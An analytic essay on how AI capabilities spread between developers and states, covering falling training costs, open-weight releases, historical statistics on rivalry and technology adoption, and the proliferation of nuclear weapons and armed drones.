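### How falling costs spread an ability

Reproducing an ability means training another model that has it, and this keeps getting cheaper. Pilz and colleagues report that training a model to recognise images in a standard test with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

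Pilz and colleagues explain the consequences with a simple model. A developer invests *i* dollars in computing, which buys *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*) operations, where *f*ₕ depends on the price and speed of chips. Those operations produce performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), where *f*ₐ depends on the quality of the algorithms, so *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Better chips raise *f*ₕ and better algorithms raise *f*ₐ, so the same investment buys more performance each year.

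This improvement in efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that every developer, including the largest, can do more with the same budget. As efficiency improves, a large investor is the first to train a model with some new ability, followed by a company with a moderate budget and eventually an individual. By then the large investor has moved on to abilities that the others cannot afford.

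Suppose the ability costs $100 million at first and a follower has $5 million. The cost must fall by a factor of 20, which takes about 2.7 years (ln 20 / ln 3) if it falls threefold a year and about 1.7 years if it falls sixfold. The follower can then afford the original ability, but the leader still has 20 times the budget, and its $100 million now buys what would have cost $2 billion at the start.

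The basic model assumes constant budgets, but leaders have been spending more. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that large investors double their spending on training every two years. At that rate, if the follower's budget stayed at $5 million and costs fell threefold a year, the follower would wait nearly four months longer to match each year's leading abilities than it did to match the previous year's. Performance ceilings, by contrast, help smaller developers catch up. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy by the early 2000s, so larger budgets soon stopped giving a useful advantage.

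Which effect matters more depends on the use. Some abilities are dangerous once they pass a certain threshold, and help with designing a pathogen might be one of them. The access effect eventually puts such abilities within many more people's reach, however far ahead the leader is. In a direct contest, such as trading or cyber defence, even a small lead over an opponent may bring a large advantage, so the leader can benefit from the performance effect even while older abilities spread.

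The model also assumes that developers can use only what they train themselves. Releasing weights removes that limit, so others get the ability at once instead of waiting for training costs to fall. If costs fall threefold each year, the follower with $5 million gets the ability 2.7 years sooner and an individual with $5,000 gets it about nine years sooner, although the individual may still be unable to afford the machines to run the AI model. Rivalry that leads to open releases should therefore make the most difference to those furthest from training a model of their own.

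### How fast the cost falls

Estimates of how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines four estimates into a central figure of about 2.5. Half the weighting goes to the cost of running models rather than training them, so the figure is only a rough guide to what a new developer has to spend.

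Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that, among the most capable models, the computing needed to reach a fixed capability falls about sixfold a year. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They assume that capability equals *k* log *F* + *b*, where *F* is the computing used in training, *k* measures how much extra computing helps, and *b* represents the quality of the training methods. When *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the computing needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δ*b*/*k*). The sixfold figure comes from a Δ*b* of 0.297 and an estimated *k* of 0.168. The fall was about ninefold among the models with the best training methods for their time, which are a better guide to what an efficient follower could do.

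*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, also follows the most efficient models. It covers 2023 to 2025, includes the extra training after a model's main run, and estimates progress at a factor of 16 to 60 per year.

For each of these rates, the table shows how long the cost of an ability would take to fall from $100 million to $5 million if chip prices stayed constant.

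| Estimate | Annual fall in computing needed | Time to reach $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, four estimates combined | 2.5-fold (range 1.5 to 7.5) | 3.3 years (7.1 to 1.5) |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 4.3 to 1.7 years |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | 1.7 years (never to 0.8) |
| Ho and colleagues, best training methods | 9-fold (range 3 to 40) | 1.4 years (2.7 to 0.8) |
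| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 1.1 to 0.7 years |

Cheaper chips shorten all these times. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of AI chips' performance per dollar about every two years. At the threefold rate, this would cut the wait from 2.7 years to 2.1.

Much of the uncertainty in Ho and colleagues' results comes from *k*, which they could estimate only from three families of Meta's Llama models. Llama 2 implies a fourfold annual fall and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one, and they do not know why the two differ so much. MIRI's figure probably overstates how fast the full cost is falling. Newer developers may tune their models to popular tests, and models that reason at length can save on training but need more computing for each answer. Developers also distilled some cheap models from expensive ones, and the cheap models' training budgets do not include the cost of the expensive ones.

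Small developers may gain less from better algorithms than the averages suggest. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), found that the gain depends on the size of the training run. For runs of 10¹⁶ operations, which a modern chip can finish in under a minute, they estimated a gain of perhaps 20-fold over ten years, less than the 32-fold hardware gain under Moore's law. An earlier estimate for language models in general was 22,000-fold. A follower with $5 million trains at a vastly larger scale and would gain much more than 20-fold, though perhaps less than a leader.

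The same research traces most of the gain to the adoption of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Researchers at Google and its subsidiary DeepMind published both advances. Followers may not get the next large improvement so easily. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* suggests that most recent progress may come from better data rather than new algorithms, and a developer can describe its methods while keeping its dataset private.

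It seems a reasonable guess that the resources a well-staffed follower needs to match a given model fall three- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a twentieth of the leader's budget would have to wait 1.3 to 2.7 years. A follower with a fifth of the leader's computing power, which is roughly China's position as estimated by Abecassis and colleagues, would trail by about 18 months at a threefold rate and 11 months at sixfold. National totals are a poor substitute for the size of individual training runs, but a much shorter measured lag would suggest that abilities were also spreading by other routes.

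This is the spread to expect if rivalry stays as it is, since the measured rates already reflect some rivalry. Companies were competing when researchers measured them, and technical commentators credited part of R1's low cost to engineers who had to work around American chip controls. Secrecy can also slow followers without slowing the leader. If secrecy kept enough new methods from a follower that its costs fell by half each year instead of by two-thirds, it would wait 4.3 years for the $100 million ability instead of 2.7.

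### Having a model and putting it to use

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that leading in invention matters less to a country's power than spreading a technology through its economy (summarised in Masoud, *Diffuse and Democratize*, 2026). Ding compares AI with electricity, which transformed American productivity only decades after the dynamo was invented, once factories had reorganised, workers had retrained and the supporting infrastructure had matured. On this view, a country could trail in frontier models and still gain more from AI than its rivals if more of its firms and public offices learned to use it.

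According to Masoud, Britain tried to keep skilled steam engineers from emigrating, but many left anyway and the technology spread. Ding concludes that no great power has ever monopolised a technology with such general uses. The steam engine is weaker evidence about today's most complex systems because, according to the Gillis, military technology became much more complex after the early age of steam.

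Use also varied between countries that had equal access to the same weights. RAND, an American research organisation cited by Masoud, found that the Chinese share of the world market for language models rose from about 3 to 13 per cent after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The share grew most in developing countries and those with closer ties to China, and less in countries allied with the United States. Many of these users probably used DeepSeek's own service rather than downloading the weights, but anyone in an allied country could have downloaded R1 on the same day as anyone in Russia. Price, trust and existing ties presumably account for much of the difference.

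The delay between obtaining a model's weights and using the model depends on how many people have to change how they work. An intelligence agency that wants a model to search for flaws in software needs some machines and a few specialists, and might be using stolen weights within weeks. A health ministry that has the same weights and wants the model in every clinic still has to connect it to patient records, decide who is liable for its mistakes and train thousands of staff.

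## Two centuries of data on rivalry and technology adoption

Milner and Solstad published probably the most direct statistical test of whether rivalry speeds the spread of technology in 2021. They wanted to explain why many countries adopt many new technologies quickly in some decades and slowly in others. In their data from 1820 to 2008, adoption was faster when power was more evenly divided among states. After a fairly small shift towards an even division, the use of new technologies grew about 31 per cent faster.

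### Measuring adoption and concentration

Milner and Solstad started from an existing dataset of how many units of each technology a country had in each year, and added about 16,000 observations, mainly to cover the years since 1990. They used twenty technologies, including railways, ships, telegrams, telephones, electricity, tractors, lorries, televisions, cash machines, computers and the internet. The resulting data cover nearly 160 countries and more than 90,000 yearly changes.

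Their outcome is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of units per person, which is close to percentage growth when changes are small. A country that goes from 100 to 104 telephones per thousand people in a year scores ln(104/100), or 0.039. They stop counting a technology once its use starts to fall in the country that uses it most, so that replacing telegrams with telephones does not count as a failure to adopt technology.

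To measure the balance of power, they took each state's average share of the world total for six resources: population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy consumption. They combined the shares into a standard index of concentration:

Syscon = √[(Σπᵢ² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)]

Here πᵢ is the share of state *i* and *n* is the number of states. The index is 0 when all states are equal and 1 when one state has everything. If three states hold 60, 20 and 20 per cent, the squared shares add up to 0.44. Subtracting one third and dividing by two thirds gives 0.16, and the square root is 0.4. With shares of 80, 10 and 10 per cent, the index is 0.7.

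Between 1820 and 2008 the index stayed between 0.22 and 0.42. AI computing capacity is far more concentrated. Abecassis and colleagues estimated that the United States had 75 per cent of it, China 15 and the European Union 5. If the remaining 5 per cent belonged to a single state, the index would be about 0.67. This is only an illustration, because the remainder belongs to many states, and a calculation with 190 of them, most holding almost nothing, gives about 0.77. Computing capacity is also a single resource, while Milner and Solstad averaged six. Their results cannot be extrapolated that far either, because at 0.67 their main estimate would imply that the use of new technologies shrinks by about 8 per cent a year.

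The index also gives little information about how many rivals there are. A system of two equal states scores 0, and so does a system of ten. But a system of 190 states in which two each hold half of everything scores 0.71. Whether two evenly matched AI powers count as a concentrated system therefore depends on whether the analyst includes countries with no AI industry.

### How much faster

The main regression relates yearly growth in a country's use of a technology to the index. It also includes wars and civil wars in the previous year, how democratic the country is, and how much the technology is already used elsewhere, weighted by distance. Some versions add income per head and military spending by neighbours and great powers.

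The coefficient on the index is −0.336, with a standard error of 0.029. A fall of one standard deviation (0.04) therefore raises average growth in use from 4.26 to 5.6 per cent a year. Use per person doubles in about 16 years at the lower rate and about 12 at the higher. A civil war in the previous year lowers growth by about 0.7 percentage points, while wars between states have no clear effect. All the variables together account for only 9 per cent of the differences in growth between countries, technologies and years, so the balance of power poorly predicts what any one country will do.

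The index is a better guide to the world average. Milner and Solstad averaged adoption across all countries and technologies, which gave them one observation for each of 188 years. The index alone accounted for 40 per cent of the variation in the worldwide pace of adoption, with a similar coefficient of −0.352. Adding the world's average level of democracy moved the coefficient closer to zero, to −0.225.

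In their *Online Appendix*, Milner and Solstad repeated the main regression on many subsets of the data. The table shows how much a fall of 0.04 in the index adds to yearly growth in each subset.

| Sample | Coefficient | Added growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| All data | −0.336 | 1.3 |
| 1900 to 2000 | −0.270 | 1.1 |
| Minor powers | −0.345 | 1.4 |
| Major powers | −0.267 | 1.1 |
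| Without communication technologies | −0.209 | 0.8 |
| Without railway network and passengers | −0.239 | 1.0 |
| Without other transport | −0.465 | 1.9 |
| Without televisions and cash machines | −0.404 | 1.6 |

The estimates all have the same sign, which is reassuring, but the largest is more than twice the smallest. The estimate for major powers, the group most like today's AI rivals, is the least certain. It is based on about 7,200 observations, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.9 points.

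Milner and Solstad argue that governments adopt technology to protect themselves. In support, they note that the effect is about 20 per cent larger without televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a confrontation with another state. But the effect is 38 per cent larger without non-rail transport, which includes the lorries, ships and aircraft that armies badly need. Military usefulness therefore does not seem to explain which technologies are most affected.

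### Overruling the opponents of new technology

Milner and Solstad explain the pattern with a formal model of the pressure on governments. A government chooses how far to support a new technology, *s*, from 0 (blocking it) to 1. Firms that depend on the old technology reward it for less support, and consumers reward it for more. With probability *p*, the country then gets into a dispute with another state, whose strength could fall anywhere from −γ to γ. A much weaker state backs down, so the two sides fight only if they are closely matched. Technology makes the country stronger, and the extra strength matters most in a close contest.

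The chance of a close contest depends on τ = *p*/γ. In equilibrium the government chooses *s* to maximise 3*V*(*s*; τ) + *g*_f(*s*) + *g*_c(*s*), where *V* is the expected result of a dispute, and *g*_f and *g*_c are what firms and consumers gain or lose from the technology itself. *V* counts three times because the government, the firms and the consumers all suffer if the country loses. As τ rises, the government wants a stronger country, and firms have less reason to oppose the technology because a defeat would hurt them too.

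In the model, doubling the chance of a dispute has the same effect on the government's choice as halving the spread in states' strength. The model has separate parameters for the intensity of rivalry (*p*) and the evenness of power (γ), but the main regression includes only a measure of evenness.

By 1853 the Swedish parliament had been rejecting proposals for state funding of railways for more than 25 years. Private attempts had failed, large landowners feared the political effects of industrialisation, and some opponents warned that railways would spread cholera. The Crimean War broke out that October, a month before parliament met. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications, and parliament soon agreed to fund the railways. The government put Colonel Nils Ericson, a naval engineer, in charge, and he planned the lines with defence in mind. By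 the early 1870s, the government was spending almost 15 per cent of its revenue on building railways.

Politicians had known for years that railways could move troops, so a new discovery about the technology does not explain the change. The case is good evidence that fear of war can overcome domestic opposition, but weaker evidence about the balance of power. The index fell by only a third of a standard deviation between 1845 and 1853, which by the main estimate would add less than half a percentage point to yearly growth. The Swedes were also reacting to a war, which might have frightened them just as much if power had been distributed very unevenly among states.

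Comin and Hobijn (2005), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, tested the domestic side of the argument on twenty technologies in 23 rich countries. They reasoned that producers of an old technology will lobby against a new one only if they have a chance of keeping their customers. The telegraph cut the time to send a page from Chicago to New York from ten days to five minutes, so couriers could not have competed even if heavy regulation had protected them. Telephones were less than three times as fast as telegraphs at comparable tasks, so telegraph companies had a better chance of keeping their customers. If lobbying matters, political institutions that make it easy should have slowed the spread of telephones more than that of telegraphs.

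This pattern appeared across the whole set. Military governments slowed a technology's adoption more if it had a close predecessor, as did legislatures that other institutions did little to restrain. Democracy had the opposite effect, and so did effective courts, though the result for courts disappeared in several robustness checks.

Milner and Solstad cite Comin and Hobijn's estimate that lobbying accounts for half the variation in the spread of technology. That estimate covers only technologies with a close predecessor. It also measures only differences between countries at the same time, because the regressions remove whatever happened to a technology everywhere at once. Milner and Solstad study those worldwide waves, and they say their work does not explain why some countries or technologies are faster than others. The two findings can both be true, since lobbies may determine which countries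 lag while world conditions may determine how much every government gives in to them.

Two of Comin and Hobijn's cases are harder to reconcile with the idea that a threatened government overrules its lobbies. Foreign powers defeated China repeatedly in the second half of the nineteenth century, yet by the century's end it had only 829 kilometres of railway. Spain, with about a nineteenth of China's area, had 13 times as much. Chinese boat owners, and officials who profited from shipping tribute rice by canal, had resisted the railways, and the authorities withheld permits. Japan had caught up with France in telephones per person just before the military took control of its government in 1932. The new government restricted foreign investment, partly at the request of established producers, and the gap reopened and did not close until 1960. Wartime destruction presumably explains some of that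 delay, but the policy began in the 1930s, when Japan's leaders clearly cared about military strength. Taylor's theory could account for both cases if the governments feared domestic opponents more than foreign ones, but testing that explanation would require an independent measure of those fears.

### Few independent events

The main regression has 82,567 observations, but the index has only one value a year for all countries. Milner and Solstad's standard errors allow for similarity from one year to the next in, for example, Swedish railways, but not for a depression or boom that affects every country in the same year, so the estimates probably look more precise than they are.

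The worldwide averages avoid this problem, but neighbouring years are still very similar. When Milner and Solstad added the previous year's growth to the worldwide regression, its coefficient was 0.81, meaning that about four fifths of any unusual growth carries over to the next year. In this regression, a fall of 0.04 in the index adds only about 0.3 percentage points to growth in the first year, rising to 1.4 points if the fall lasts. If the index is as persistent as growth, a common rule of thumb implies that the 188 years provide about as much information as 40 independent years, and less if the index is more persistent. The largest jumps in concentration came after major wars, so the number of distinct historical events may be smaller still.

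Milner and Solstad also checked the order of events with Granger tests, which measure whether past values of one series help predict another beyond what the second series' own past predicts. Past changes in concentration helped predict adoption, whether the tests used one, two, three or four years of history. Past adoption did not help predict concentration at the usual levels of significance, although with three years of history it came very close to the 10 per cent threshold. The order matters because Drezner and others argue that technology also reshapes world politics. Milner and Solstad accept that the two probably affect each other in the long run.

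A Granger test cannot rule out a third cause that moves the index first and adoption later. A war, for example, can change the index by ruining some powers and sparing others, and the survivors then rebuild with newer equipment. In the five years after each world war, growth in use was 2.4 percentage points faster than the other variables would predict. Concentration also tended to be high in those years, so the estimate understated the effect when it ignored reconstruction. It grows in size to −0.377 once Milner and Solstad account for this.

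They dealt with several other worries in the same way:

- Steel and energy appear both in the index and among the technologies. Removing them from the index left a coefficient of −0.382.
- A country's own growth changes the index. Calculating it from all the other countries gave −0.317.
- Adoption might simply follow invention. Controlling for the number of inventions left the worldwide effect significant, but reduced the coefficient to between −0.09 and −0.20.

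Trade is a more serious omission. Countries that trade freely can buy foreign machines more easily, and trade expanded and collapsed in the same decades that the balance of power shifted, but no regression includes trade or a simple time trend. The economists who did the lobbying study found in a separate paper, quoted in Glenbrook's *Technology Adoption*, that countries adopted technologies on average 47 years after their invention, and that newer technologies spread faster than older ones. Without a time trend, some of that acceleration would show up as an effect of any long drift in the index. Milner and Solstad tried to exclude such coincidences with a model that separates lasting changes from temporary ones, and the effect remained. But the worldwide version of that model implies that adoption overshoots by about 70 per cent whenever it adjusts, which is hard to believe of railways and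 power stations.

Milner and Solstad have posted their data on Harvard Dataverse, so other researchers could settle some of these questions. Cambridge University Press' *Crossref Citations* lists 15 later works, the latest from 2024, and none has a title that suggests a replication or a critique.

### More rivals or fiercer ones

Milner and Solstad use low concentration as a sign of fierce competition. Their *Online Appendix* shows that the world had more wars, more military disputes and higher military spending when concentration was low. But the number of states grew several-fold over the period, and more states will have more disputes even if each is just as peaceful. The share of states entering a dispute in a given year is a fairer measure, and concentration explains only about 1 per cent of its variation.

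Multiplying the paper's estimates together gives a rough idea of how much of the effect could pass through military disputes, but the result depends on how disputes are measured. When the index falls by 0.04, the rise in the number of disputes would account for about 0.95 of the 1.3 percentage points of added growth, and the rise in the share of states entering disputes would account for about 0.05. States can feel threatened without a military dispute, so the smaller figure does not refute the theory, but it leaves most of the effect without a measured cause.

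During the Cold War, when rivalry was intense and two states held much of the world's power, technology adoption was about 1.8 percentage points a year slower than the index and the other variables would predict. The period was unusual in many ways, including the trade barriers between the blocs, but it offers no sign that hostility between two dominant powers speeds adoption worldwide.

Milner and Solstad's most relevant test of the number of rivals uses a different measure, the number of possible coalitions of great powers that would hold at least half of all the great powers' resources and would need every member to do so. If three powers hold 60, 20 and 20 per cent, the largest power alone is the only such coalition. If they hold 40, 30 and 30, any two can combine, so there are three. In the main data, each additional coalition was associated with growth in adoption about 0.3 percentage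 points faster. In the worldwide averages, the effect fell to zero once they controlled for democracy. When they used earlier values of the data to guard against reverse causation, the effect was zero in the country-level data but not in the worldwide averages. The result for the share held by the top four states held up in all of these tests. The evidence that adoption slows when a few states hold most of the power is therefore stronger than the evidence that adding a great power speeds it up.

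### Adoption without secrets

Milner and Solstad note that for most of the technologies and years in their data, states took few steps to stop transfers, and those steps often failed. The data therefore show how quickly countries used technology they could mostly buy, not how quickly technology escapes a leader that tries to keep it secret. The data also cover only physical things, leaving the spread of ideas to later research, so they exclude most of what a follower wants from a frontier AI developer.

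Milner and Solstad agree that a few dominant powers can more easily agree to withhold a technology. They add that when many states are powerful, each has more to gain from selling it, especially to its rivals' enemies. They expect this to matter most for cutting-edge technology, such as the machines used to make chips, and for technology close to the core of military power, such as missile guidance. They concede that their own theory, which is about demand, may apply less well to these technologies. Frontier models that developers keep private seem to belong among them, and the regressions do not test what happens to such technologies.

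Open-weight models are closer to the technologies in the data, because any government can get one and the remaining obstacles are largely domestic. A medical profession that lobbies against automated diagnosis is in much the same position as Sweden's landowners. If Milner and Solstad are right, governments will override such groups sooner when power is less concentrated among states. They also found that countries responded more strongly to their neighbours' adoption when power was less concentrated, which suggests that use would spread faster from one country to the next. But they found no link between concentration and the pace of invention, so their results give no reason to expect better models sooner.

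## Three earlier cases: nuclear weapons, armed drones and encryption software

Milner and Solstad's data cover technologies that governments mostly allowed anyone to buy. Governments tried much harder to restrict nuclear weapons, armed drones and strong encryption software. Only ten states have acquired nuclear weapons. Eighteen had armed drones within about two decades of the first American drone strikes, and by the late 1990s anyone with a personal computer could get encryption that nobody was known to be able to break. Rivalry worked differently in each case, partly because copying a bomb, an aircraft and a computer program takes very different amounts of effort.

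### Soviet espionage and the first copy

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. American intelligence had thought 1953 was the most likely date. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, had given Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium design by June 1945, and the device tested in 1949 was nearly a copy of it. Most historians estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme one to three years. David Holloway, who wrote the standard history of the programme, judged that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information.

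The Soviet Union took four years to turn the design into a bomb because it still had to produce the plutonium. It had little uranium at first, and its first large plutonium-producing reactor did not start until June 1948. Soviet troops had found about 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in Germany in 1945. Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the weapon, recalled being told that this find saved about a year, so it may have helped nearly as much as the spies did. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, also lists German scientists and Swedish centrifuge technology as outside help, and notes that every state with the bomb has used more than one route to it.

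Soviet physicists also had their own design, lighter and more powerful than the American one, which they tested in 1951. Soviet leaders wanted the American design first because they knew it worked. Espionage therefore saved the programme some research and let it avoid the risk of starting with an unproven design. Fear of the United States clearly drove the effort, as Waltz's theory of imitation would predict for a state with one overwhelming rival.

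The information Fuchs passed on is closer to a stolen training recipe, which a follower could use only after finding the chips, the data and the engineers. Stolen model weights would save far more work, since they resemble a finished bomb with the plutonium already inside. Fuchs's case is a reasonable guide to how much work the theft of AI methods might save, but it would badly understate the value of the weights.

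### When states help others to the bomb

Some states have given nuclear technology away deliberately. Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, studied "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with bomb designs, weapons-grade material, or the plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel. His data run from 1951 to 2000. According to Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008), he found that three strategic conditions matter:

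- A state is less likely to help a country over which it has a large military advantage, because a bomb there would limit its own freedom to use force.
- It is more likely to help a country that shares an enemy with it, because the enemy then bears the cost.
- It is less likely to help anyone if it is vulnerable to pressure from a superpower, since superpowers have interests everywhere and so dislike new nuclear states anywhere.

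France helped Israel from 1959 to 1965, after the Suez crisis had shown how little force France could still project. China helped Pakistan, which served as a counterweight to India. Soviet help for China in the late 1950s fits Kroenig's theory less well, because a superpower was arming its neighbour. Kroenig explains this case by pointing to their common enemy, the United States. There are few cases to begin with, and his narrow definition of assistance reduces the number further, so one that fits poorly matters a lot.

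Kroenig found in *Importing the Bomb* that sensitive nuclear transfers were an important determinant of which states went on to get nuclear weapons. Pressure not to provide such help works best on states that rely on a superpower for their defence because, according to the Cato Institute's account of his argument, they have too much to lose by angering the superpower.

Surprisingly, commercial motives had little effect in Kroenig's data, while Gheorghe gives them a much larger role in the same market. They differ partly because she counts ordinary reactors as well as sensitive plants, and companies competed to sell reactors much as they compete to sell aircraft. But she also describes France offering plutonium-extraction plants to win business, so the two accounts conflict over sensitive plants too.

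Kroenig's second condition suggests how hostility between states could spread AI weights. A government might give a capable model to its rival's enemies, or encourage its companies to publish one, because the rival would suffer more than it would. But France and China chose who received their nuclear help, so a government following this reasoning closely would pass the weights privately to a friendly state rather than have them published.

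### Whether two rivals restrained the spread

Gheorghe divides the states in the nuclear market into buyers, suppliers and "thwarters", the great powers that try to stop dangerous sales. If there are many suppliers and no agreement among them, a buyer can use competing offers to get better equipment, lower prices and weaker inspections. Thwarters can prevent this by forming a cartel, in which every supplier follows the same rules. Gheorghe expects this to work best with one great power, less well with two, and worst with several. When there are two or more, she expects a cartel to be harder to form the fiercer their rivalry is.

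Nuclear suppliers had no cartel, so India could play them against one another. In the early 1950s it negotiated with France for a research reactor and made sure that other Western suppliers heard about it. Britain supplied a better design in 1955. Canada and the United States then provided a larger reactor and the heavy water to run it, while India let the American government believe that the Soviet Union might offer more. The American government wanted to prevent the spread of the bomb, but it sold technology anyway, partly because it thought a Soviet or French sale would come with fewer restrictions. India used the Canadian reactor and an extraction plant of American origin to make the plutonium for its 1974 test.

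The test alarmed suppliers, and in 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union began to create the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In January 1976 its members adopted guidelines against selling enrichment or extraction plants to countries that had none. South Korea was then trying to buy an extraction plant from France and reactors from Canada. The United States threatened to cut off finance and trade for South Korea's existing reactors, Canada threatened to withhold the new ones, and France agreed to withdraw from its sale if compensated. South Korea began to give way in January 1976.

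Gheorghe's evidence includes the supplier of each of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or extraction plants. The table shows her counts of nuclear states and an annual rate calculated from them.

| Period | Great powers and their rivalry | States that acquired the bomb | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 to 1974 | Two, intense rivalry | 7 | 0.23 |
| 1975 to 1990 | Two, milder rivalry | 2 | 0.13 |
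| 1991 to 2014 | One | 1 (South Africa gave its weapons up) | 0.04 |

There were two great powers throughout the first two periods, so comparing them is a rare chance to look at the intensity of rivalry alone. The rate nearly halved from the first period to the second. But a change from seven to two, over periods of different length, could easily be chance, and the first period includes the United States itself, which nobody could have stopped. The boundary between the periods is also debatable, because the superpowers signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, several years before the period of milder rivalry begins.

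Early (2020) offers two other explanations for the decline. Treaties, inspections and norms against the bomb accumulated over these decades regardless of the balance of power, and suppliers learned from India's nuclear test what was unsafe to sell. If he is right about learning, suppliers would not return to the sales of the 1950s even if rivalry became as fierce as it was then. He also points out that no one could test Gheorghe's predictions about several great powers, because there has been no period with several great powers since 1945.

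South Korea's failure to buy a plutonium plant is not strong evidence of superpower cooperation, because American leverage within its own alliance might have been enough to prevent the sale. The would-be suppliers were American allies, and South Korea was very unlikely to buy from Moscow. Romania, which could deal with both blocs, had more success. In 1978, after the guidelines were in force, it bought shielded chambers for handling used fuel from a French company on easier terms than an American company had offered. Its scientists used them to extract a little plutonium in 1985.

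In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why the superpowers cooperated. Both had to take part because stopping a determined state takes substantial resources, and a superpower that restrained only its own allies would leave the other side free to arm. Their cooperation was feasible only because most states would give up the bomb if they expected their neighbours to do the same, which left just a few to coerce. The paper traces the superpowers' change of mind to experience with their own allies. France became less cooperative within NATO once it had nuclear weapons, and China broke with Moscow. Coe and Vaynman tested their formal model against superpower reactions to states that refused to join the treaty or violated it. They concluded that the regime had substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had doubted.

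The historian Leopoldo Nuti, who reviewed the argument alongside Maddux and Macdonald (2017) in *Article Review Forum 68*, gives more weight to the Soviet Union's ability to strike American cities. He argues that once both sides were vulnerable, sharing nuclear arms with allies became too dangerous, and that Moscow worried mainly about West Germany, not China. He also thinks that both governments put their wider contest ahead of nonproliferation when the two conflicted. After Soviet forces entered Afghanistan, for example, the American defence secretary, Harold Brown, said that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being", and Pakistan later acquired nuclear weapons.

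The two rivals, then, restrained the spread of nuclear weapons better when their relations improved, and one of them relaxed its efforts when relations worsened. We can only theorize about whether they did better than five or six great powers would have, because nuclear history contains no comparison, though the next few decades may provide one. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* describes an approaching three-way arms race among the United States, China and Russia and argues that competition between them is already eroding the system they inherited.

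A similar agreement between the United States and China on dangerous AI models would be harder to keep. The nuclear cartel controlled large plants that few countries could build and that inspectors could visit. It could also survive an occasional lapse like the sale to Romania, because each sale equipped only one country. If a model's weights were released even once, every country with enough chips to run it could use it.

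### Armed drones and the seller outside the agreement

Seven industrial countries formed the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 as an agreement among suppliers rather than a treaty. Its members promise to refuse nearly all requests for systems that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The founders were thinking of missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, but the test depends only on range and payload, so it also covered large drones such as the American Reaper. For years the United States sold armed drones to hardly anyone except Britain.

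China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004, but the members never admitted it. In the following decade it began to sell armed drones to countries that Washington had refused or was unlikely to approve. Michael Horowitz told The Cipher Brief that more than 15 countries had armed drones and that most had acquired them from China. He said American restrictions had given China an opening to build military ties even with American partners such as Jordan. *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2016) counted almost a dozen countries with armed drones, and *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?* (Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz) later counted eighteen.

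*Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) is the fullest study of which countries acquired armed drones. It follows countries year by year from 1994 to 2019 and separates those that pursued armed drones from those that obtained them. Threats such as terrorism helped explain which countries did so, as a theory based on fear would predict, but a country's type of government also mattered, and its effect changed over time. Between 1994 and 2010, democracies and non-democracies did not differ significantly in their decisions to pursue armed drones. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies were significantly more likely to obtain them, which Horowitz and colleagues attribute to China's entry into the market.

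The comparison between types of government makes this more convincing than a simple rise after 2011 would. Electronics became cheaper for everyone, and armed groups threatened elected governments as well as dictators, so neither change can easily explain why the gap opened. The gap could also reflect demand, because the Arab uprisings began in the same year as the study's second period and may have made frightened autocrats want armed drones more, whoever was selling them. Eighteen owners are too few to separate these explanations precisely.

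The ability to make drones mattered less once another country was willing to sell them. Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017), in *Droning On*, used an earlier dataset that included unarmed drones. They found that states facing security threats were more likely to acquire drones, and that technological capacity strongly predicted which states got the most advanced ones. A threatened government with little aircraft industry could buy from China without having that capacity. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2020) report in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* that by late 2020 Nigeria had used armed drones against Boko Haram, Iraq had used them against Islamic State, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had carried out deadly drone attacks in Yemen and Libya.

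E-International Relations' *Kill Empowerment* argues that the regime supported China's entry by keeping China's main competitor out of the market. But the regime's rules can't be the whole explanation, because many of the drones China sold carried well under 500 kilograms, and members had much more discretion to sell drones of that size. Turkey, a member, became a large exporter with a drone that carries about 150 kilograms. The United States was cautious about exporting armed drones of any size, which left buyers for both China and Turkey.

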